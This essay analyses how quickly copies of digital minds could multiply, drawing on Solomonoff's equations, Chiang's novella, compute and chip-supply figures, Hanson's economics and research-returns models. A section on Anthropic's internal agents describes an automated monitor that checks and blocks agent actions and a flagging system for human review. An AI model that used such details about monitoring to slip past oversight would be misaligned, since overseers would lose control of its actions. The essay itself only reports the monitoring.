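# How fast a population of copyable digital minds could grow, and whether the need for a body would slow it

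## The argument from copying and the objection to it

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. A computer can copy software in minutes, so a second digital mind should take far less time to make than the first. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that the first human-level machine would soon have a great many copies, and that the copies would work on designing better machines. Critics reply that human-level understanding develops through life in a body, an upbringing among other people and a long programming effort, and that a fast computer does not speed up any of these. Both sides could be right, because a slow step in making the first mind may not have to be repeated for the second. How fast the population could grow depends largely on which slow steps have to be repeated.

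### From one machine to ten thousand

The older half of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not involve a population of machines, since one machine that designs one successor is enough.

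Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff (1985) put numbers on the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for, including computer science. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because one machine can pass the contents of its memory to another. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were advancing computer science, and thought that ten thousand copies of the first machine could exist within little more than ten years. Hardware costs were halving about every four years, and the artificial computer scientists would help speed up the building of more.

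He then wrote the process down. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and call the human community 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the yearly spending on machines. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. The two equations are:

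*dc/dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

The research community grows at a rate proportional to the budget, *R*, times the computing power each dollar buys, *c*. In turn, *c* grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, *A*, at 0.1733, so that *c* would double every four years if the community stayed at its human size. Because the community and *c* speed up each other's growth, both grow faster than any exponential, and *c* goes to infinity at a finite date. This takes a little under five years for *R* = 1, about eleven for *R* = 0.1, and between twenty-one and twenty-two for *R* = 0.01. A budget one hundredth the size therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

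Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations break down as the date approaches, though he still thought hundredfold growth in eleven years very likely. Two of his assumptions matter more for the present question. He assumed that a new machine needs no training and starts work the day someone buys it, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper, however long a chip factory takes to build.

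Programming every shade of meaning into a machine seemed to him too hard for people to do well, and he thought it better for the machine to learn English as a child does, starting with very simple sentences. But he denied that the second machine would have to start again from those sentences.

### More able, faster, more numerous

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished ideas that earlier writers had tended to conflate. An intelligence explosion is a rise in machines' ability, while a speed explosion is a rise in how fast they think. Chalmers also traces the argument for a speed explosion to Solomonoff. According to this argument, if machines as clever as people double computing speed every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole series takes four years. Either explosion could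 happen without the other, and Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. In a footnote, he adds that Solomonoff also discusses what "we might call the 'population explosion'", a rapidly increasing number of artificial AI researchers.

The footnote's point deserves more attention than it got. A thousand copies of a competent mathematician could check a thousand proofs in an afternoon, while one copy running a thousand times faster could work through a single very long proof. Neither more copies nor more speed guarantees the idea that a better mathematician would have had. Still, growth in number, speed and ability can reinforce one another, and in Solomonoff's equations the growing population makes computing cheaper, which enlarges the population again.

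Solomonoff himself doubted that the number of researchers was the right measure. In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do far more than *n* times the science, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they hold, while separate scientists are limited to speech. On that view, fewer, larger minds would use the hardware better than ten thousand separate researchers and would match the human community sooner.

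Applying the distinction to present systems requires a few terms. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the network does its tasks well. The weights hold what the network has learned, and they are easy to copy because they are stored in computer files. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and working memory. Two instances with the same weights start with the same knowledge but may be doing quite different work an hour later. A generation is a new model more capable than the last, and making one normally takes a new round of training. Copying weights therefore produces more instances of the same generation but does not by itself produce the next generation.

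The term "digital mind" is also ambiguous. Some writers mean a system that can do what minds do, such as plan, argue or write programs, while others mean a system that is conscious, one that has experiences. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour in his argument, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. A company that runs a million instances of one capable model has a million digital minds in the first sense. In the second sense it might have a million, none, or some number that depends on whether instances with the same weights count separately. How fast a population could do research is a question about capability, so from here on "digital mind" means a capable system unless consciousness is expressly at issue.

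### Twenty years in the world

The best-known statement of the objection is in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). It follows "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world and start out knowing almost nothing. A company, Blue Gamma, sells them as pets that customers teach. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, spends years raising one of them, Jax. Late in the story she tries to interest a robot maker in the digients, but fails. The firm wants a superhuman intellect that is a product rather than an employee. Ana concludes that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter procedure gives the same result.

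These are a character's thoughts, but Chiang appears to share them. Yeh, who interviewed him for *The Believer*, credits him with the idea that it takes at least twenty years of steady effort to "make a useful person".

The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, turns the story into an argument about real machines. She writes that present systems encounter the world through a narrow channel of questions and answers, and that "train" is the right word for what is done to them because nobody teaches them as a parent teaches a child. In her account, a general AI would need input from several senses and the ability to act physically and socially. It would learn physics and causation by handling objects, and the word "cup" by drinking from one. This last point is part of a long debate over grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Stinson mostly reports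 these requirements as what experts believe, without describing the experiments behind them. Her low opinion of chatbots also dates from the period of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, so it does not establish what later systems understand. Her claim about senses and action does not depend on that opinion and needs a separate answer.

Chiang's account of what is slow differs from Stinson's in one respect. Blue Gamma's newborn digients need a few months of their own time to learn how to see, how to move their limbs and how solid objects behave. The company runs them at high speed in a "hothouse", so this stage takes about a week of real time. Blue Gamma slows them to real time once they are ready for language and social life, because they then need people, who can't be sped up. In the novella, then, the need for company slows growing up more than learning to use a body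 does, at least when the body is simulated.

### What happens when the digients are copied

Copying appears throughout the story and covers two different operations. One is to start a new infant from an old design, and a copy made this way still has to grow up. The digients Marco and Polo share the same "genome", but Polo began life when Marco was two, and they have distinct personalities. A customer who bought an instance of the Jax design kept it for a year and says it never got much beyond baby talk.

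The other operation is to copy a digient together with everything it has learned. A digient called Drayta learns to solve the logic puzzles in online games. His owner releases copies to the public, which need no training of their own, and soon so many players bring a Drayta along that the game companies consider redesigning their games.

Andro, a digient whose owner trained him as a personal assistant, is a more instructive case because the first attempt fails. A software company tries out copies and finds that they all have his skills but will work only for the original owner. Disguising the new boss as the old one fools a copy for a couple of hours at most. The company then buys the archive of Andro's saved states, and the owner goes back to earlier ones and retrains from there. It takes several years to get an Andro who will work for anyone. But the retraining has to succeed only once,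 because the company can then copy the result, and it goes on to sell hundreds of thousands of copies.

Ana herself grants, directly after her thought about the twenty years, that it is possible to take a snapshot of all that experience and duplicate it without limit. She grants this to make a moral point, that each copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect. Stinson quotes the text before and after this concession but omits it. For a dispute about growth, it is the most important clause in the book, because if a snapshot carries the twenty years of experience with it, those years delay only the first mind and not its copies.

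The novella does contain a harder case for believers in an explosion. Researchers put copies of digients that can read on private islands stocked with text and software, then run the islands at accelerated speed to see whether a civilization appears. The copies form aimless troops and lose the skills they had. Redesigned islands do somewhat better, but none of the populations begins to progress towards advanced technology. The researchers blame the genome. Derek, Marco's owner, blames the lack of upbringing because he thinks a mind "needs cultivation by other minds". The copying works, but it doesn't lead to anything better than the originals. The story is not evidence, since Chiang could have written the islands differently, but it clearly illustrates how a population explosion could occur without an intelligence explosion.

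### Four places for a delay

The claim that "it takes twenty years" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which part of the process takes that long. There are four possibilities, and their consequences differ greatly.

The twenty-year delay may come before the first mind exists. The population would then start to grow twenty years later, but would grow just as fast once it started. Most of what Stinson says about senses and physical action concerns this stage, as does the long programming effort.

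The delays may apply to each copy. Suppose that every mind has to grow up for itself, and that each grown mind spends twenty years raising one other. The population then doubles every twenty years, as a human population might. Growing from one mind to ten thousand takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about 265 years, whereas Solomonoff allowed ten years. Human carers could shorten that, but only if there were enough of them to match the number of new minds. Of the four kinds of delay, only this one would prevent a population explosion outright while leaving the first mind possible, and Drayta and Andro offer the least support for it. A short delay on each copy would slow growth much less. If a new instance needs three months to learn its job, ten thousand instances can learn during the same three months.

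The delay may instead fall on each new generation. If every more able design needs its own twenty-year upbringing, five generations take a century, no matter how many copies of each are running. Stinson also doubts that each generation would produce a better one, because social and practical skills would have to improve at every step along with programming skill. She cites a study in which openness, conscientiousness and introversion were the traits most closely associated with programming ability, but a study of differences between people is weak evidence about machines. Good's definition also already requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so a machine that was brilliant only at programming would not meet it. Stinson's doubt does apply to anyone who expects programming skill alone to sustain the process.

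Finally, the delay may come in the physical work that the population does. Stinson lists what an ambitious AI would depend on: mines, ports, roads, factories, server farms, power grids, and people willing to keep them going. The digients face this kind of problem when their virtual world closes. The new one cannot run them, and their remaining owners, about twenty people, cannot afford the programmers who could move them across. Jax loses most of his social life as a result, though nothing is wrong with his mind. A large population of fast thinkers could draw up plans for a chip factory quickly but would then have to wait for it to be built. That wait would limit the population's size as well as its output, since every instance needs a computer that someone has to build.

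## How a digital mind is copied, and what limits the number of copies

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) gave the case for rapid copying its usual form in *Intelligence Explosion*. They listed "duplicability" among the advantages a machine would have over a brain. As in Solomonoff's argument, only the first AI takes a long effort to make. After that it can be copied, or as their colleague Steve Rayhawk put it, "instant intelligence; just add hardware". The population of digital minds can therefore expand until it fills the available hardware, and Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it might soon outnumber people.

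Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that copying can spread skills as well as increase numbers. A person who takes a course improves only her own work, but an AI's owner can copy its exact current state, including its memories and acquired skills, much as a backup program copies the state of a computer. If one AI becomes 10 per cent better than the rest at earning money per dollar of rented hardware, its owner can replace the others with copies of it, making the whole population 10 per cent better. Muehlhauser and Salamon call a set of copies or near-copies a "copy clan", and they expect a clan whose members share goals to escape some of the coordination problems that limit human groups. Unlike a human worker, a copy clan could respond to a hundredfold pay rise by working a hundred times as many hours a day, provided its work can be split into parts that run in parallel.

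Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily, "provided computer hardware is available". They expect people to build the hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. The number of minds could then grow exponentially, or faster, until something else runs short. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of a human lifetime.

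Shulman and Bostrom also discuss turnover. A company can delete a digital mind and immediately run a mature copy of the newest edition on the same machine, while human parents wait nine months for a baby. Economic pressure could make such replacement very frequent, so that many digital minds would be mature but recently started and soon to be deleted. This affects growth because a better generation of software could take over all the existing hardware in about the time it takes to send the files, whereas better schooling takes decades to spread through a human workforce.

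### Eighty-four seconds

Neither paper gives a copying time, but we can estimate one for a current AI model. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they make a file of 8.4 trillion bits. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second transfers the file in 84 seconds, and a 10-gigabit link takes 14 minutes. Real transfers take somewhat longer, because disks and network protocols rarely allow data to move at the link's full speed.

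Each computer that receives the weights can send them to another, so the number of machines holding the file can double every 84 seconds. Starting from one machine, the file reaches more than a thousand machines in 14 minutes and more than ten thousand in just under twenty. Solomonoff allowed ten years to reach ten thousand. The calculation assumes that the machines already exist, are idle and have fast links to one another.

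The chips then have to load the weights into their own fast memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, works through an example of this step. The example is Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that anyone can download, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Nvidia chips. Epoch stores each weight in half a byte, so the full set takes up 500 gigabytes, less than 4 per cent of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The chips can read through all the weights in about 0.9 milliseconds.

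Most of the remaining memory is free for running many instances from the one loaded set of weights. A language model writes its output in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the chips have to read through the weights, but one reading can advance a whole batch of separate tasks by a token each. Each instance needs its own KV cache, a working memory that holds intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far. In Epoch's example, this cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. A new instance on a loaded rack therefore needs no second copy of the 500 gigabytes of weights, and it starts when somebody sends the rack a new request.

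### What a copy inherits

A new instance inherits the knowledge, skills and habits of reasoning that training left in the weights, along with any faults. It does not inherit working memory. An instance that has spent hours debugging a program has read the code, tried some repairs and ruled out several causes, but a new instance knows none of this. A new instance also cannot use files, tools or accounts until someone gives it access.

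An operator can also copy the model's working memory, which is held in a cache. By Epoch's figures, the cache for 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, is roughly 4.5 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can transfer in less than half a second. The second instance continues from where the first one was, and the two then diverge. This is the closest real equivalent to selling Andro with his training intact, but it is more limited, because the cache holds only as much text as the model can take in at once and is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it. Getting what the model learned on the job into its weights is harder than copying the cache.

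Even if the weights held the results of twenty years in a robot body, the transfer would still take 84 seconds.

### Capacity divided by need

The number of instances that can run at once follows from a simple division:

*N* = *C* / *c*

Here *C* is the computing capacity available for running instances, and *c* is the capacity that one instance needs. Both can be measured in tokens per second.

Epoch AI estimates, using a model it adjusted to match 111 real test runs, that one GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. It assumes that a user expects at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing the rack's output by that speed gives *N* ≈ 11,400 instances per rack. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of a newer version, the GB300. Together they could produce some 20 billion tokens a second,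 enough for about 570 million instances. The two types made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing at the time.

The number of instances falls steeply when they have more to read, as when they work through a large body of code. With 128,000 tokens to read for every 1,000 written, Epoch estimates 500 million tokens a second for the same racks, enough for about 14 million instances. The chips and weights are the same, and *c* is still 35 tokens a second, but *C* falls fortyfold because the chips have to process far more text for every token they write.

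The speed of each instance does affect *c*. Thirty-five tokens a second is about 26 words a second, roughly ten times as fast as people talk, and slower instances would need less hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. If so, the owner of a data centre could run many slow minds or fewer fast ones and get about the same total amount of thinking.

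Counting instances is also different from counting workers. Milkweed, in the personal blog post *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, does an hour of expert human labour in half an hour on tasks that models can already solve. That makes each chip equivalent to two workers, compared with nearly 160 instances per chip in the short-request example. The newer chips are several times faster, but this explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from how much text a model processes to do an hour's worth of useful work, including false starts and repeated reading. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made the same conversion in October 2025, in what it called a speculative calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises the result as tens of millions of workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

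All these estimates assume present models. If a mind as able as a good human researcher needed a hundred times as much computing per instance, the estimate of 14 million would fall to 140,000. Nobody knows what the factor would be, and it affects the size of the first population more than the speed of copying does.

The makers of the first digital mind could soon run many thousands of copies without new chips, because they would already own the hardware they trained it on. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in ninety days. In the next ninety days, the same machines could produce at most about 90 trillion tokens, or 11.6 million a second, enough for some 330,000 instances at 35 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently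 when they generate one token at a time.

A need for bodies could change this estimate, depending on what the body is for. If a digital mind needs a body only to learn, its copies inherit what it learned, so the estimate does not change. But if each instance needs a body to do its work, *N* cannot exceed the number of suitable robots, however many chips there are. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, a third of the lower estimate of instances.

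### How fast the hardware grows

Once copies have filled the hardware, *N* can rise only if *C* rises or *c* falls. Suppose that *c* stays fixed and that *C* grows by a factor *g* every year. The doubling time in months is then

*T* = 12 ln 2 / ln *g*

For *g* = 4, the doubling time is six months. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The world's stock of AI computing power grew a little more slowly, tripling in 2025. Epoch AI projects that the capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow 3.4 times a year, doubling in just under seven months. That is about 200,000 times the 84 seconds a transfer takes, so faster networks would have almost no effect on the size of the population.

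Meanwhile *c* is falling, though the rate is harder to estimate. In a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling (or halving) time |
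|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing, 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size | 3.4 | 6.8 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024–2025 | about 4 | 6 months |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Demand for tokens | about 10 | 3.6 months |
| Cost of a given level of performance | 13 (fall) | 3.2 months |

Multiplying the growth in hardware (3.4 times a year) by the fall in cost (13 times a year) overstates the growth of *N*. The product is about 44 times a year, which would double *N* every 2.2 months. The fall in cost comes partly from cheaper and better chips, which the growth in hardware already includes, and partly from sellers' pricing decisions. It also applies to a fixed level of performance, which newer and smaller models often reach with much less computing. The number of minds as able as the best model of two years ago can therefore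 grow very quickly, but the *c* of today's best model need not fall, because that model may be larger than its predecessor or write more tokens before it answers.

There is also no guarantee that *g* will stay near 3 or 4. Epoch AI finds that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of processors, held back the production of AI chips in 2025. Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of a chip's components. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026. Its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

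Chips also need buildings and electricity. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre can be built in two years or less. In January 2026, the world's AI hardware could draw about as much power as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch's researchers have argued that electricity is less of an obstacle in the United States than most people think, but two of them expect growth in computing to slow because larger projects take longer to complete.

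The hardware also has other uses. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply, though it calls its measures of demand imperfect. A company that wanted a million more copies for its own research would have to turn away paying customers or outbid other buyers of chips. The largest companies have some room to do this, since OpenAI and Anthropic use less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI expects they could increase their share quickly for a few years. After that, it argues, continued growth would require an economic transformation.

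### Thirty thousand agents

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An agent here is a running copy of a model with access to tools and a task that takes many steps. The number is three times Solomonoff's ten thousand, but these agents are not the artificial scientists he had in mind. Raj's *AI is now building AI* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area of research the company measured.

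Anthropic's 30,000 agents are few compared with the estimates above. Epoch's numbers imply about 300 instances per rack with long requests, so 30,000 agents would fit on roughly 100 of the 48,000 racks that Nvidia had sold. Anthropic has not published the size of its models, which may need far more computing than Kimi K2.6, but even if each agent needed ten times as much, a thousand racks would be enough. A worldwide chip shortage therefore does not by itself explain why the company ran 30,000 agents rather than three million.

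Cost, other customers' demand for the same chips, and the supply of tasks that people can set and check are more likely to limit the number of copies. Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how checking scales. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Because software does nearly all of this checking, the number of human reviewers doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of agents. But the monitors also need computing power, which raises the effective *c*.

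### Wages at the cost of hardware

The arithmetic so far gives the number of copies that could run, but someone must also find them worth paying for. Hanson has studied this economic question for decades, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy staffed by brain emulations, software that reproduces the workings of particular scanned brains. His economics applies to any worker an employer can copy, however it was first made.

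Let *w* be what one copy earns in an hour, and let *p* be the hourly price of a unit of computing. A copy that needs *c* units costs *cp* an hour to run. As long as *w* is greater than *cp*, anyone with access to the software can make money by running another copy. The additional copies compete for the same work and lower *w* until it equals *cp*, at which point expansion stops. From then on wages follow the price of computing, so if that price halves, wages halve too. In an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson modelled what happens to human wages in the meantime. At first machines do only the few jobs that suit them best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises human wages. When machines can do most jobs, human wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

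Shulman and Bostrom take up this argument and call the end point machine subsistence, a wage that just covers the cost of running the machine. That wage might be too low to support humans, or older digital minds that need more hardware for the same work. A digital mind does not need food, housing or transport, so its subsistence wage could be far below a human's.

There are signs of the first stage of this process. Milkweed cites research in which models completed tasks for less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have cost, counting only tasks the models could do reliably. On such tasks *w* is well above *cp*, so by Hanson's argument, use should increase rapidly. The tenfold yearly growth in tokens looks like such an increase. Nobody pays Claude, so the price of tokens takes the place of wages here.

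This mechanism depends on competition, though. If a single company owns the only model that can do a certain job, it can limit the number of copies to keep the price up, as the owner of a patented drug can. A government could tax or limit copying with similar results. While chips are scarce, *w* and *cp* can also become equal because *p* rises. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to raise the price of access to the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. In that case chip owners collect the gain, and the population grows no faster than chip plants can supply hardware. Wages would fall to the low level Hanson describes only after the supply of hardware had caught up.

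### Factories that build factories

Digital minds might supply the missing hardware themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which this could happen. AI systems would first direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with present technology the combined stock of robots and factories could reproduce itself about once a year. Much later, molecular-scale machines might reproduce in days or weeks.

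Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches much the same yearly figure using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be free to staff them. People consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did all the work, the economy could manufacture its own workforce and reinvest nearly everything. Binder uses a method of John von Neumann's to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow, and finds that output would double about once a year. Construction time makes the doubling time longer, but it remains well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would be 20 months.

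Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost hardly changes the result. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would start more slowly than these figures suggest, because few of the necessary machines exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

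These rates are slower than the present growth of AI hardware, which doubles in about seven months. The chip industry can grow that fast only while it is small and can draw money, materials and skilled people from a much larger economy. Self-building factories would matter later, once AI hardware had become a large part of the economy. They could then keep *C* doubling every year or two, when its growth would otherwise slow towards the few per cent a year at which the rest of the economy grows.

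Binder acknowledges that some tasks may resist automation, but argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This works best if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, but some tasks, such as adjusting the machines that print circuits on silicon, take years to learn. He also argues that if some governments forbade the build-out, it would move to whichever state or country allowed it. He grants that industry might be slow to adopt the new machines, but expects this to cause a delay of a few years at most.

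Past attempts cast some doubt on the premise. The Economist recounts that in the 1980s General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, using only machines. The robots could not tell one car model from another or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the plant. In 2024 the world still had only 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Binder would say that the old machines were strong and precise but could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, which is consistent with the failure at Saginaw.

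*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a factory that Fanuc opened in Japan in 1981, where robots built other robots with about 100 people supervising. Fanuc expected output to rise from $70 million in the first year to $300 million after five, partly by using its own robots. At that rate, output would double about every 29 months. Robots have been able to assemble robots for 45 years, but their numbers have not exploded. The obvious explanation is that there were too few jobs such robots could do, a limit that a mind able to control them well would remove.

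Binder argues that an AI able to do every job that people do remotely could also operate a robot, since remote work already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Critics who think that understanding depends on a body would deny that an AI could learn to do all those jobs from text and images. If they are right, people would still have to build the hardware, and the population of digital minds would grow only as fast as human industry could expand. Their objection therefore applies to self-building factories but doesn't affect whether digital minds can be copied.

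The robots need not look like people. Binder expects tools mounted directly on robotic arms, and *Toward deep automation*, an essay by Eric Drexler, likewise rejects the picture of factories full of humanoids working with their hands. Specialised machinery is usually faster, but someone has to design it, install it and get it working for each process. Chip plants are the hardest case, and the number of digital minds depends most directly on them. An input-output table records what a chip plant buys and what equipment it holds, but not how long the engineers took to get the first good chips out of it.

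## Whether more copies bring better minds sooner

While a population of digital minds waits for new chip plants, its members could look for ways to do the same work with less computing, so that more of them fit on the existing chips, or they could try to train a more capable successor. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how the pace of software improvement changes as more researchers work on it. Improvements might come faster and faster, or they might become harder to find so quickly that the extra researchers only keep the pace from dropping.

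### Researchers against difficulty

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. To apply it to AI, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it gets out of a unit of computing, and let *L* be the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and if it is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by only 1.4. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once the easy ones are gone, and δ sets the starting pace. Solomonoff assumed that researchers never duplicate one another's work and never run out of easy ideas, so his equations correspond to λ = 1 and β = 0.

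The number of human researchers grows only through hiring, but with digital researchers *L* rises along with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is usually called the returns parameter, *r*. Under steady growth, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires if *r* is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

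Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 13.8 months | 3.6 years | 20.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |

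Close to the threshold, the early doublings take similar amounts of time whether *r* is above or below it. The second takes eleven and a half months at *r* = 1.07 and nearly fourteen at *r* = 0.83, a gap that ordinary ups and downs in research could hide. The tenth doubling is complete twelve years later at *r* = 0.83 than at *r* = 1.07.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use this approach to study what happens once AI systems do all AI research. They conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. In the simplest version of the model, each digital researcher is as good as a human one and the stock of chips stays fixed, so any acceleration must come from software.

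Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown 2.51-fold a year and research staff 2.36-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives *r* = 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. Most of the ranges include values above and below 1.

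In this model, better software keeps reducing *c*, the computing that each instance needs, so the hardware can run more and more researchers of human ability. The researchers never become cleverer, however high *r* is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and adds that it is something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

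### What the thousandth copy adds

An estimate of *r* from past research already includes the penalty for people working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, ten thousand researchers make progress a hundred times as fast as one, but if it is 0.3, only about sixteen times as fast. Copies could do better than people, because the copy clans that Muehlhauser and Salamon described would waste less effort on misunderstandings and rivalry than a human department does.

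But copies have had the same training, so they will tend to miss the same things. A standard formula in statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging the answers of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only an illustration, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and so are ten thousand copies.

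This applies when all the copies judge the same question, such as which line of research to pursue. If they work on separate problems, more copies still get more done, though all of them may miss the same kind of mistake. An owner can lower the correlation by giving the copies different evidence and instructions, or by mixing models from several companies.

Some steps take just as long however many copies are available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for the time AI systems take to design a successor, train it and put it to work. If this is never less than three months, at most four generations fit into a year, and each can improve on the last by only a finite amount. This rules out the outcome of Solomonoff's equations, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. That outcome would require generations to shorten towards zero quickly enough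 for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each generation might multiply ability by a larger factor than the one before. More efficient software can also shorten the next model's training, a possibility Eth and Davidson consider, but training will probably reach some minimum length. That minimum would be longer if each new generation needed its own physical experience.

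### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Copying a researcher does not add computing power, and the copies compete with experiments for it, because a chip running a researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time. Careful thought can replace some experiments. A researcher with few chips can choose tests more selectively or try ideas on small models first, but most ideas eventually need a proper trial.

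In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily labour can replace computing. More researchers can make up for scarce computing if σ is above 1, but only to a limited extent if it is below 1. Suppose the two start with equal weight, and the number of researchers then rises ten-thousandfold while the computing for experiments stays the same. If σ is 2.58, effective research effort rises more than three-thousandfold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers would not raise it further.

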